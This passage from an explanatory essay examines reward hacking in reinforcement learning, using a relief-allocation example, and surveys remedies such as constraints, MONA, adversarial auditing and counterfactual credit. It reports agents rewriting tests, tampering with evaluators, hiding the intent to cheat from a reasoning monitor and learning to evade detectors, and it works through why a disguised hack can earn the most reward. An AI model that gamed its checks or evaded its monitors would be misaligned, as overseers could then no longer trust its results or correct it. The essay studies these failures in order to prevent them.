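The loss from fairness depends on how the agency measures benefit. If it added the two service rates instead of counting people, the sum would be 1 however it divided the truck-days, so an even split would lose nothing. The 2011 paper also gives an upper limit on the loss. If two groups could each gain the same maximum benefit, and the agency can mix plans freely, then doing the best for the worse-off group reduces the total benefit by at most a ninth. With ten such groups, the limit is about two thirds. When the agency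 counts people, the loss in the example can exceed a ninth because A has far more people to serve than B.

None of these figures can show whether fairness is worth the loss in efficiency. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), which tests how language models make economic decisions, notes that a manager who must choose between efficiency and equality may have several correct answers. So the objection succeeds unless there is evidence that this system's designers wanted fair coverage.

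The best evidence dates from before anyone saw the agent's plan. It might be a legal duty to serve every district, a minimum coverage target in the agency's instructions, or a record of what its human planners did. If the planners had 100 truck-days last year and sent 20 of them to B, they served 8,800 people when they could have served 10,000, so they accepted a 12% reduction in exchange for some coverage in B. One such decision is weak evidence, because they may have had another reason, such as pressure from a local politician. Regret after the event is weaker still, because designers have a motive to disown a plan that embarrasses them. Without any such evidence, the plan may be harsh, but there is no basis for calling it reward hacking.

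### Designers who chose a low weight

If the designers did value fairness but knowingly gave it a low weight, the agent seems to have done what they told it to do. For example, they might have added the bonus for the worse-served district with a weight of 5,000, although B gets nothing at any weight below 6,000.

This is right if the designers knew that a weight of 5,000 would leave B with nothing and used it anyway, because the written reward then expressed their purpose. People in B, or the donors who paid for the trucks, might object strongly, but they would be objecting to that purpose.

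But a designer can know the weight without knowing its effect. A designer could easily expect a weight of 5,000 to give B some coverage, or expect a weight that worked before the landslide to keep working after it. In both cases the designers chose the number deliberately and got a plan they didn't intend.

The useful question is whether the designers would have accepted the plan if they had seen it in advance. Their answers may differ, since members of a team can agree on a weight but expect different results from it.

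### Plans that also lose on the written reward

A plan that neglects B can also score badly on the written reward, as the greedy plan did when the agency had enough for everyone but the road to B was about to close. That is a search failure. If the designers called it reward hacking, they would try to fix a reward that already ranks the right plan first.

But, as Skalse and colleagues point out, a policy can hack a reward without being the best one under it. An agent that learned to give B nothing after starting with an even split would still have raised its written reward from 7,000 to 9,000, even if it wasted ten truck-days in A. The third premise is therefore too strong. It is enough that training moves the agent to a plan that scores higher on the written reward but serves the purpose less well.

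Separating the two kinds of failure is harder when nobody knows the best plan, but a control used by Fish and colleagues would help. In one of their tests, a language model assigns tasks to workers and has to trade efficiency against equality. They also measure the model's competency, which is how well it does in the same or a very similar setting with only one clear goal. If a model can't maximise output even when nobody asks it to be fair, an unequal allocation is weak evidence of how it weighs efficiency against equality. A separate reliability score measures how consistent the model's choices are. Most of the recent models they tested scored high on both competency and reliability.

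The same control would apply to a trained relief agent. Its designers could train a copy only on the total number of people served, using problems small enough for a solver to find the best plan. If the copy came close to that plan, poor search would be a less likely explanation for the neglect of B.

### Fairness measures that disagree

A plan can look better on one measure of fairness and worse on another, so it is hard to say that such a plan serves the purpose worse. In the earthquake study, for example, the first-come-first-served rule had a lower Gini coefficient across zones than the plan with a service floor, but it served far fewer casualties in its worst zone.

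Measures disagree even more once they cover a long period. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the competing definitions. Return parity requires the total reward that two groups can expect over time to differ by no more than a set amount. Effort-based definitions compare how much each group has to do to get a good outcome. A relief plan might give two districts equal supplies over a year but require people in one of them to walk all day to collect theirs. That plan could satisfy return parity and fail an effort-based test.

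The disagreement matters less when one plan is worse on every measure the designers might have had in mind. Compared with an even split, giving B nothing lowers the worse service rate and widens the gaps between the two rates and between the numbers served, so it is less fair by any of these measures. But the choice between an even split and a plan that serves 2,857 people in each district does depend on the measure, so neither plan is clearly unfair. In close cases like this, the designers need to name their measure before training starts. Otherwise, the agent's critics and defenders can each pick a measure that supports their view.

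They also need to say which plan they are comparing it with. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the comparison is with the agency's ordinary practice. If the agency used to split its trucks evenly, an agent that gives B nothing serves the purpose above worse than the agency did. But if the agency already neglected B, the agent may only have continued an old failure, which would not be reward hacking under that definition.

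### Equality as the score

An agent can also game a fairness metric. The simplest way is to serve everyone equally badly, since two districts with service rates of 10% are as equal as two with rates of 90%.

Suppose the road to B closes after 20 truck-days, so B's service rate can't exceed 20%. The agency can use its remaining 80 truck-days in A or leave them idle.

| Plan | Served in A | Served in B | Total served | Lower service rate | Gap between rates |
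|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the other 80 in A | 8,000 | 800 | 8,800 | 20% | 60 points |
| Use 20 in A and leave 60 idle | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 20% | 0 |

If the reward is the total number of people served minus a penalty for the gap in service rates, each extra truck-day in A serves 100 people and widens the gap by one percentage point. When the penalty is more than 100 per point, the agent earns the most reward by leaving 60 truck-days idle, which withholds aid from 6,000 people in A without helping anyone in B. A bonus based on the lower of the two service rates avoids this problem. That rate is 20% under both plans, so the plan that serves more people earns more reward.

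Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, find the same contrast in a model of lending. A lender chooses a minimum credit score for each of two groups, balancing its own losses against unfairness. They consider two measures of unfairness. The egalitarian measure is the difference between the burdens that rejection places on the two groups, and the Rawlsian measure is the burden on the worse-off group. Giving more weight to the egalitarian measure can lower the better-off group's acceptance rate, but doing the same with the Rawlsian measure never lowers either group's rate.

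This doesn't make the Rawlsian measure entirely safe. Once the worse-off group has as much as it can get, what everyone else receives doesn't affect the measure, so a reward with no other term would be no lower if the trucks sat idle. Some people also value equality for its own sake, even when it lowers the total, and designers who held that view would accept the idle trucks. For most relief agencies, though, the idle trucks would clearly raise the score while failing the purpose.

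### Fair decisions now and wider gaps later

Equal treatment at one moment can leave a group worse off later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank that lends to two groups with different credit scores. In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and drops by 150 after a default. If an applicant repays with probability ρ, the average change from receiving a loan is

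$$\Delta = 75\rho - 150(1 - \rho)$$

A loan therefore raises an applicant's score on average only if ρ is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only from applicants whose ρ is above 0.8. So a bank that simply maximises its profit will lend only to people whose scores should rise because of the loan.

A rule that the bank must lend to the same share of each group can change this. Suppose that in the disadvantaged group, 20% of applicants repay with probability 0.9, 30% with probability 0.7 and 50% with probability 0.4. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

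| Share of the group that gets loans | Riskiest borrowers' chance of repaying | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | 90% | +10.5 |
| 50% | 70% | +12.75 |
| 80% | 40% | −5.25 |

Raising the small group's lending rate to 50% helps that group. But if the other group is much larger and the bank's most profitable rate there is 80%, the bank will lose less by raising the small group's rate to about 80% than by cutting the large group's. The bank then lends to many people in the small group who are likely to default, and that group's average score falls.

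Liu and colleagues found this effect in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black applicants, while ordinary profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, equal rates did not lower that average, because a more cautious bank lends less to both groups. Requiring equal rates only among people who would repay did not lower Black applicants' average score in either case.

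The simulation covers one round of lending and assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same on average. If a refusal does lasting damage, lending more becomes more attractive. Liu and colleagues also show that fairness rules help in more cases if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. The result is a warning about one rule under certain conditions and gives no general reason to prefer unrestricted profit.

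The bank in this model follows the rule fully, and the harm arises because equal lending rates are a poor proxy for the group's welfare. The same could happen in food relief if an agency counted equal deliveries as fair and sent food to a district that couldn't store it.

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) simulates such decisions over many rounds. An agent accepts or rejects people from two groups, and the share of qualified people in each group changes in response. The paper compares short-sighted agents, which reduce errors and unequal acceptance rates in the current round, with reinforcement learning agents that count both over the whole run. The main test fitted the population to Adult, a standard dataset, and ran for 150 rounds from each of 16 starting points.

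The short-sighted agents drove the two groups' qualification rates apart. One of them, which weighted accuracy and fairness equally, also violated its own fairness condition more and more over time. The reinforcement learning agents raised qualification rates in both groups and had lower average losses. In a simpler simulation, where accepting many people brought large gains at first but reduced qualification later, the learning agent gave up the early gains.

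Whether the short-sighted agents hacked their reward depends on how the designers defined it. If the reward covered all 150 rounds, the agents didn't hack it, because they earned less than they could have. If it scored each round separately, they did hack it, because they did what was rewarded and the designers had left out the effects on later rounds. Getting the agents to consider later rounds would help in either case, but only the second requires a new reward.

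These results come from simulated populations that follow assumed rules. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can validate the approach without trying it on real people, which may raise ethical problems. It would also be hard to tell the people affected that they must accept unfair treatment now to make the population fairer later.

The data can also hide a widening gap. Gohar and colleagues describe research on predictive policing in which sending more police to an area leads to more recorded incidents, which then justify sending still more police. A relief agency that estimated need from its own teams' reports could create the same loop. Districts with many teams would report more unmet need, and a district without teams would appear to have none.

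Taking these later effects into account can also favor fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a policy that looks like a reasonable compromise before deployment can turn out worse for both the lender and the applicants than a fairer one. Under the Rawlsian measure, this happens for all sufficiently low fairness weights if disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point end up less costly to the lender after being accepted than after being rejected. Designers who calculate the price of fairness from today's data can therefore overestimate it.

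But the lender can gain even when applicants become worse off. If the lender's loss counts wrong decisions, it can fall because applicants have become less qualified. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. Whether the lender accepts or rejects, it will be wrong half the time. If the applicant's chance drops to 10%, the lender can reject and be wrong only 10% of the time. Someone who saw only a fairer policy and a more accurate lender might miss that applicants had become less likely to repay.

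### A negotiator that made fewer deals

There is one small experiment with GRPO in which the reward itself was about fair outcomes. siddharthmb, in *2026.RA.Fairness-GRPO*, describes a version of the language model Qwen3-8B that trained by negotiating with copies of itself in groups of six. The reward came from each party's surplus, which is how much better it did than by walking away. If $z_i$ is party i's surplus on a normalised scale, its reward was

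$$R_i = (1 - \lambda)\,g(z_i) + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}_j\, g(z_j)$$

The function g is the logarithm of z down to z = 0.01 and a straight line below that. A logarithm drops steeply near zero, so a party that gains almost nothing lowers the average a lot. One version of the model trained with λ = 0, where each party's reward depended only on its own outcome, and the other with λ = 1, where every party received the average. The figures below compare both versions with the untrained model on 24 games not used in training.

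| Measure | Own outcome (λ = 0) | Group average (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall welfare (normalised Nash welfare) | −0.185 | −0.109 |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 81.7% to 56.5% | 81.7% to 66.8% |
| Deals worse for some party than walking away | −8.7 points | −7.9 points |
| Welfare among deals that left nobody worse off | +0.014 (may be chance) | −0.040 |
| Gini coefficient among those deals | −0.008 (may be chance) | +0.023 |

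Training reduced the number of bad deals largely by reducing the total number of deals. If the second and third measures are both shares of all negotiations, the λ = 0 model lost almost two acceptable deals for every bad one it avoided. The λ = 1 model lost slightly less than one, but the acceptable deals it still made were less equal than before.

The shape of the reward may explain why a negotiator refuses deals. If walking away counts as a surplus of 0 and the straight line continues at the slope of the curve, no deal scores about −5.6, a good deal with a surplus of 0.2 scores about −1.6, and a bad deal with a surplus of −0.1 scores about −15.6. A party that sees more than a 29% chance of the bad deal therefore does better by walking away. Refusing can be sensible for a negotiator that is poor at recognising bad deals, although it would score higher if it learned to recognise them.

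It is unclear whether this was reward hacking. The average reward rose by about 0.6 in both versions during training, while welfare fell in later tests, which is the pattern expected from reward hacking. But the rise was on the training games and the fall was on unfamiliar ones, so the models may have learned something that didn't carry over. Reporting the written reward and welfare on the same games would help settle the question. An audit of the transcripts found no degenerate strategy, and the models took more turns (25.1 per negotiation, up from 20.5) while agreeing less often.

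The models also became more selfish in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other player refuses. The untrained model proposed a 60–40 split. Both trained versions proposed to keep 96.7%, and the other player always accepted. Rewarding the group average therefore didn't produce a general habit of sharing.

This is an informal result from a self-published model page. siddharthmb registered the experiment plan in advance and presents the outcome as a failure, which makes selective reporting less likely. But training stopped after 24 of the 200 planned steps because each step took about 17 minutes. Welfare worsened between steps 10 and 24, and it might have kept declining or recovered in a full run.

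### When the label fits

A fairness trap is reward hacking when the designers wanted fair coverage, didn't knowingly accept its loss, and trained an agent that earned more of the reward as written by giving it up. The agent must also have been able to carry out a fairer plan that the designers would have preferred, after accounting for any drop in total help. The same conditions apply when the reward measures equality and the agent gives up total help for a higher score.

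| Case | Does the label fit? |
|---|---|
| The designers wanted only the highest total, and B got nothing | No. The agent did its job |
| They knew their fairness weight would leave B with nothing | No. Others may dispute their purpose |
| They expected the weight to protect B, but neglecting B scored higher and training led there | Yes |
| The agent neglected B although serving B would have scored higher | No, if the reward matches the purpose. The search failed |
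| The agent left trucks idle to close the gap, and the designers also wanted people served | Yes |

By these conditions, most of the evidence from relief and allocation tasks doesn't clearly show reward hacking. Proximity dispatch after the earthquake was a fixed rule with no reward to hack, and the language models that allocated unequally had not been trained on those tasks. The closest case is the pandemic simulation by Ballhaus and Narain, in which agents gamed a reward for generosity. A larger bonus for giving away ventilators led to more unhelpful transfers and more deaths.

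## What prevents shortcut policies, and which failure each remedy addresses

Designers need to know which failure they have before they choose a remedy. The pandemic agents needed a different reward because they earned a bonus for giving ventilators away, whereas the robot that kept walking into the water needed to find its goal.

### Constraints in place of weighted penalties

Designers who want an agent to avoid something usually subtract a penalty from its reward, and they have to guess how large to make it. In constrained reinforcement learning they set a limit instead, and the training program finds the penalty. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the average return of a policy π, $J_C(\pi)$ is the average cost it incurs (such as how often it tampers with a test), and d is the limit, the problem is

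$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The Lagrangian method turns this into ordinary training with an adjustable penalty weight λ. The agent is trained to raise $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, and after each round the program updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\right)$$

The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. The step size η controls how quickly the weight changes.

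Meng (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, trained agents under five such limits, including 0.02 for tampering with the evaluator and 0.03 for skipping verification, with η at 0.05. If tampering averages 0.10, it exceeds its limit by 0.08, and its weight rises by 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 per update. Removing the constraints raised measured hacking from 3.9% to 12.9% but lowered average task success only from 78.9% to 77.1%, so a designer watching only the success rate would hardly have noticed the increase in hacking.

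The main weakness is that the limit applies to an average, so an agent can stay within it and still tamper in some attempts. The agent may also exceed the limit for a long time before the weight has risen enough to prevent this. A hard rule outside the agent, such as making the test files read-only, holds in every attempt. Both approaches cover only the kinds of misbehavior that designers thought to measure.

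### Paying for progress only when the result is correct

Designers who add intermediate rewards can protect them with a gate, so that the agent collects them only if the final result passes:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] \times (1 + c \times \text{progress})$$

Here progress is a score between 0 and 1 for the intermediate steps, and c sets how much it counts. With a gate, a policy that never passes receives a reward of 0. Hu and colleagues rewarded progress in failed attempts too, and accepted the risk that a policy that never passed could outscore one that sometimes did.

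Even with the gate, a policy that passes less often can earn a higher average reward. With c at 0.25, a policy that passes half the time with perfect intermediate steps averages 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625, while one that passes 60% of the time with no credit for its steps averages 0.6. A smaller c makes this less likely.

With a gated bonus, failed attempts all receive the same reward again, so GRPO has nothing to compare in a group with no success. Gating therefore suits tasks that the agent can already finish sometimes, where the designers want to favour sound successes over lucky ones. It also relies entirely on the final check, so an agent that passes by rewriting its tests receives the bonuses too.

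### Training a detector against a deliberate hacker

Many rewards come from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Its mistakes are hard to list in advance, so designers can't easily write constraints against them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other to find these mistakes.

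The first model, the Hacker, earns reward for responses that the reward model scores highly and loses reward when the second, the Auditor, flags them. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. It needs examples of exploits to learn from, but not every high-scoring response by the Hacker is one. Beigi and colleagues therefore rank the Hacker's responses by

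$$S = (1 - C) \times G$$

where G is how far the response outscores the one people preferred, and C is how closely its difference from the rejected response matches the difference between the preferred and rejected ones inside the reward model. A response with G = 2 and C = 0.9 gets S = 0.2, since it seems to have improved in the way people wanted. With C = 0.1 it gets 1.8 and is probably an exploit.

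Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train a fresh model on the gated reward $R \times A^\gamma$, where γ sets how severe the gate is. With γ at 1, an exploit that scores 8 but has only a 10% chance of being genuine earns 0.8, while an honest response that scores 5 with a 90% chance earns 4.5. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Gives in to a user's wrong objection | Average summary length (tokens) | Games the tests on coding tasks | Solves coding tasks |
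|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The third row shows that the Hacker's discoveries are useful by themselves, and the last row shows that the gate improves on them. But the model still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The gate also works only if rewards are positive. A flagged response with a reward of −2 and a 10% chance of being genuine would get −0.2, which is better than an honest response with the same score would get. Each task took a single response, so the results don't show whether an Auditor could recognise a shortcut spread over fifty steps.

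### Optimising one step at a time

Some shortcuts depend on preparation in an earlier step. An agent that writes its own tests in one step and a program in the next can write easy tests so that the program will pass. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent such multi-step plans, including those an overseer wouldn't recognise as hacks.

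Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so when a program passes its tests, the agent is also rewarded for having made those tests easy. Short-sighted training, with the discount factor γ set to 0, credits an action only with its immediate reward. This removes the incentive to write easy tests, but also any incentive to write good ones. MONA also excludes rewards from later steps, but it adds to the immediate reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

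Suppose the program passes thorough tests 30% of the time and easy tests every time, and an overseer rates the two sets of tests 0.9 and 0.1. The credit for the first step is:

| Method | Thorough tests | Easy tests | What the agent learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 1 | Easy tests |
| Ordinary short-sighted training | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| MONA | 0.9 | 0.1 | Thorough tests |

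The DeepMind researchers tested MONA on this coding task and two others. In one, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, and it could use the summary to hide information that it wasn't supposed to use. In the other, an agent in a gridworld could block a camera with a box and so collect reward for moving more boxes than it should. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned the multi-step hack in all three tasks, while those trained with MONA did not. The language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they are limited evidence about long tasks.

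MONA reduces performance because the agent can't learn from results the overseer didn't foresee. If the overseer rates an unusual plan at 0.5 when it is worth 0.9, and a familiar plan correctly at 0.6, the agent picks the familiar plan and gets 0.3 less value. Ordinary training would eventually have found the better plan. In the coding task, the agent trained with MONA also earned less written reward than the agent that hacked, which is the intended result.

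In MONA, the overseer must judge each action before seeing its outcome. If the rating of the tests depended on whether the program later passed them, the agent would again be rewarded for writing easy tests. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that are completed and rewarded within a single step. Designers also can't apply it through whole-trajectory GRPO, which gives every step the same advantage, so they would have to compare alternative actions at each step.

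### Crediting the steps that made a difference

A successful attempt can contain useful steps, useless ones and shortcuts, and GRPO reinforces them all equally. Counterfactual credit instead estimates what would have happened without a particular step. In Meng's method, the program replaces an action $a_t$ with an alternative $a'_t$ and lets a frozen copy of the model, μ, finish the task from each. If Y is the final score between 0 and 1, the action's credit is

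$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}_\mu[Y \mid a_t] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[Y \mid a'_t]$$

For example, if three of four continuations succeed after a search and one of four succeeds without it, the search gets a credit of 0.5. A step labelled "verification" that leaves the success rate at three in four gets no credit, although a method that rewards verifying would have given it some.

Meng uses four kinds of replacement: deleting the step, paraphrasing it, substituting other evidence and altering a tool's output. A validity check rejects replacements that break the format of a tool call or have too little support from the evidence. Without this check, measured hacking rose from 3.9% to 5.2%.

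The main comparison covered long documents, household and science simulations, and web tasks. All three methods in the table generated nearly four times as much text as ordinary supervised training. "Under attack" means another model wrote prompts designed to help the agent evade the detectors.

| Method | Task success | Measured hacking | Hacking found by people | Hacking under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
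| Extra computation only | 71.8% | 11.7% | 12.3% | 16.8% |
| Same counterfactual data, ordinary step rewards | 75.4% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| Counterfactual credit | 78.9% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 7.1% |

The middle row is the useful comparison because that agent had the same counterfactual data, checks and constraints. The remaining difference comes from how the program used the data to assign credit.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. The detectors wrongly flag 3.1–4.2% of honest attempts, so they would flag about 3.6% of attempts even if an agent never hacked. If the agent hacked in 4.6% of attempts, as people found, the detectors should have flagged nearly 8%, but they flagged only 3.9%. Meng may have measured the error rates on different attempts. The paper also gives two different sets of results for one sensitivity test. The methods rank in the same order on every measure,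 so the ranking is more credible than the exact rates.

A more basic weakness of counterfactual credit is that it can reward an agent for corrupting the final check. Suppose a program passes its tests 15% of the time if the agent leaves them alone, and every time if the agent rewrites them. The rewrite then gets a credit of 0.85, the difference between the two pass rates, because it did cause the success. A separate penalty is needed to discourage it. In Meng's ablations, removing the constraints raised hacking to 12.9%, compared with 8.8% when the counterfactual reward was removed.

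Meng found a similar division of labour when testing a related version of the method on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts:

| Counterfactual credit | Constraints | Answer and evidence both correct | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30.14% | 17.30% |
| Yes | No | 36.15% | 14.05% |
| No | Yes | 31.03% | 9.59% |
| Yes | Yes | 36.82% | 6.28% |

Credit assignment accounted for most of the improvement in answers, and constraints accounted for most of the reduction in unsupported claims. The improvement in answers also depended on reliable checks. When Meng corrupted 20% of the training labels, the method's lead over a comparison method shrank from 3.9 points to 0.1.

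### Penalising attempts that resemble a shortcut

Wu and Tang used the shortcut direction they had found inside their coding models to change the reward before GRPO compared attempts. They call this Advantage Modification. The program measures each attempt's activity along the shortcut direction and converts it into a score z, which is how many standard deviations the attempt lies above its group's average. In the version that worked best, attempts with a positive z have their reward multiplied by

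$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. Other attempts keep their full reward. (Wu and Tang write that they read the activity at the last token of the prompt. Attempts at one problem share a prompt and would all get the same score, so they presumably mean the last token of the response.)

Raising the strength α from 1 to 2 reduced how often Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests from 84.0% to 24.9%. This is probably because a successful rewrite, which earns 3.5 points before the multiplier, can still earn more than an honest failure at α = 1. With z at 1, it keeps about 0.94 points, compared with 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. At α = 2, the same rewrite earns about −1.62. The multiplier makes the reward of every above-average attempt negative at α = 2, although Wu and Tang describe it as a discount.

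They compared it with two alternatives. One removed the shortcut direction from the model's activity while it was writing. The other subtracted a penalty whenever Claude 4.5 Haiku judged that an attempt exploited the evaluator.

| Method | Phi-4-mini: rewrites tests | Phi-4-mini: solves problems | Llama-3.2-3B: rewrites tests | Llama-3.2-3B: solves problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
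| Removing the direction while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Advantage Modification also reduced rewriting from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. It outperformed the judge only modestly on Phi-4-mini, the model Wu and Tang used to choose α, but by at least as much on Llama-3.2-3B. When the models had no access to the tests, the method barely affected how many problems they solved.

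The penalty depends on how each attempt compares with its group's average, which becomes a problem once every attempt in a group rewrites the tests. Rewrites that score above the average on the shortcut direction lose their reward, while those below it keep all 3.5 points. GRPO then reinforces the rewrites that look least like shortcuts.

### Restricting the direction of learning

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict how training can change the model, without trying to recognise hacks. The accumulated change in each weight matrix can be split into directions ordered by size. In a run without hacking, the largest direction stayed much the same between steps 20 and 80, with an average similarity of about 0.8. In a run with hacking, the similarity was roughly 0.2 lower.

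They therefore train the model briefly on clean examples, record the K largest directions of change, and then allow reinforcement learning to move the model only along those. If G is the gradient (the change that training would otherwise make), the program uses

$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^\top G$$

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ gives more weight to the larger ones.

The test used Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Deng and colleagues measured the true reward on problems without the loophole:

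| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

If the batch size in the paper counts attempts, one pass takes about 95 steps and two take about 190, so the table stops before the runs with five and ten directions began using the loophole, at about step 200. This makes the method look better than it does over a longer run. The run with one direction avoided the loophole for all 400 steps. The method therefore delays hacking, and a designer who allows more directions in order to improve performance gets less protection.

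Drifting in a new direction may not cause hacking, since a model that adopts a very different strategy would presumably change in new directions anyway. Removing part of the gradient can also make updates smaller, so a comparison with ordinary training that uses smaller updates would help separate the effect of update size from the effect of removing that part. Deng and colleagues present the work as preliminary and haven't yet tested it on tasks with many steps.

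### Demonstrations and curricula

None of these changes to the update can reinforce a strategy that the agent never tries. Çağatan and Zhao tried exploration prompts and entropy bonuses, but these didn't solve the problem. Designers can also train the agent to imitate successful attempts before reinforcement learning begins. If demonstrations raise an agent's chance of finishing a task from 1% to 20%, the share of groups of four attempts that contain at least one success rises from about 4% to 59%.

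Demonstrations can have a much larger effect on a strategy that requires many consistent choices. If they raised the boat's chance of going forward at each cell from 10% to 95%, the boat would make the last seven moves of its lap in about 70% of tries instead of almost never.

Training a model on examples first doesn't prevent it from learning to exploit a wrong reward. Beigi and colleagues started with models trained this way, and Llama-3.1-8B gamed 3.8% of coding tasks before ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.9% after it. Examples can also teach shortcuts. In Meng's tests, the agent trained only on examples had a measured hacking rate of 18.9%, higher than that of any agent trained further with reinforcement learning.

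A curriculum starts the agent on tasks that it can finish and makes them harder as it improves. Wu and Tang tested only the first step, by giving models easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but the weaker Llama-3.2-3B went back to rewriting the tests. Wu and Tang didn't then move Phi-4-mini on to harder problems, so nobody knows whether it would have stayed honest.

Easier problems may not be a lasting remedy. A model that solves 60% of problems, and whose programs all compile, averages 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.3 points, still well below the 3.5 for a reliable rewrite. The easier problems may have worked because Phi-4-mini stopped trying rewrites before it discovered a good one. If so, this lock-in would prevent the shortcut only until the model happened to try a rewrite that passed.

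### Whether agents learn to avoid the detector

A detector that affects the reward becomes part of what the agent is trained on. Suppose it catches 90% of obvious hacks but only 10% of disguised ones, and a caught hack earns nothing. For a coding model like Phi-4-mini, which averages about 0.96 points for honest work, the options are:

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Obvious hack | 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 |
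| Honest work | 0.96 |
| Disguised hack | 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 |

With the detector, honest work gets more reward than an obvious hack, but a disguised hack still gets the most. Whether training produces disguised hacking depends on whether the agent ever tries it.

An agent can learn to evade a monitor that is used to penalise it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported penalising a coding agent when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough training, the agent still cheated but no longer mentioned it. The Hacker in Adversarial Reward Auditing also learned to get past its detector, the Auditor, although Beigi and colleagues had trained it to do so. They had to keep updating the Auditor and store old exploits so that it could still detect them.

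Other results suggest that Meng's agent did not learn to fool the detectors. If it had, people reading its attempts should have found much more hacking than the detectors did. They found 4.6%, compared with the detectors' 3.9%, and the gap was about as small for the other two methods. On kinds of attack that the detectors had never trained on, the agent's hacking rate was 6.4%, compared with 10.2% for the agent with ordinary step rewards. The 7.1% rate under adaptive attack is weaker evidence because those attacks came from prompts after training. They show how the finished agent responds to a new temptation, but not what it would have learned from further training against the detectors.

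Wu and Tang's results are also partly reassuring, because they counted actual rewrites of the tests, which an agent can't hide by lowering its shortcut score. Rewriting fell by at least three quarters in all four models. But training lasted only 200 steps, and 15% to 25% of attempts still rewrote the tests. The shortcut scores of those attempts would show whether the models had begun to disguise their rewrites.

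Beigi and colleagues argue that a frozen Auditor is safe because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and the final model is under less pressure to do so. Some pressure remains, because the final model's reward rises with the Auditor's confidence. In their coding tests, GPT-4 judged separately whether the model had gamed the task, so evading the Auditor can't by itself explain the drop in gaming to 18.4%. Designers can do the same by keeping at least one check, such as a human audit, out of the reward.

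These results conflict less than they seem to. An agent can evade a detector if it can keep the hack while changing what the detector checks, such as its written reasoning. Evasion is harder when the detector checks the outcome itself, such as whether the test file has changed.

### Applying the remedies to the two districts

The relief agency with 100 truck-days served 10,000 people in district A and nobody in district B. If its purpose includes B, the simplest remedy is a service floor that reserves 40 truck-days for B and lets the agent allocate the other 60. The 100 truck-days then serve 7,600 people in total. The agent needs no training to respect this rule.

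If the agent has to learn the floor, a plain Lagrangian penalty has the same problem as the weighted bonus. With a share x of the truck-days going to B, the agent maximises

$$10{,}000 - 6{,}000x - \lambda(0.4 - x)$$

Its best plan gives B nothing while λ is below 6,000, and everything once λ is above it. The weight can swing back and forth across 6,000, so that B gets 40% on average during training although no single plan gives it that. Meng's version adds a penalty for the square of the shortfall, which smooths the jump. If the added penalty is 15,000 × (0.4 − x)² whenever x is below 0.4, the best plans are:

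| Weight λ | Share to B with the plain penalty | Share to B with the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 30% |
| 5,400 | 0% | 38% |
| 5,940 | 0% | 39.8% |

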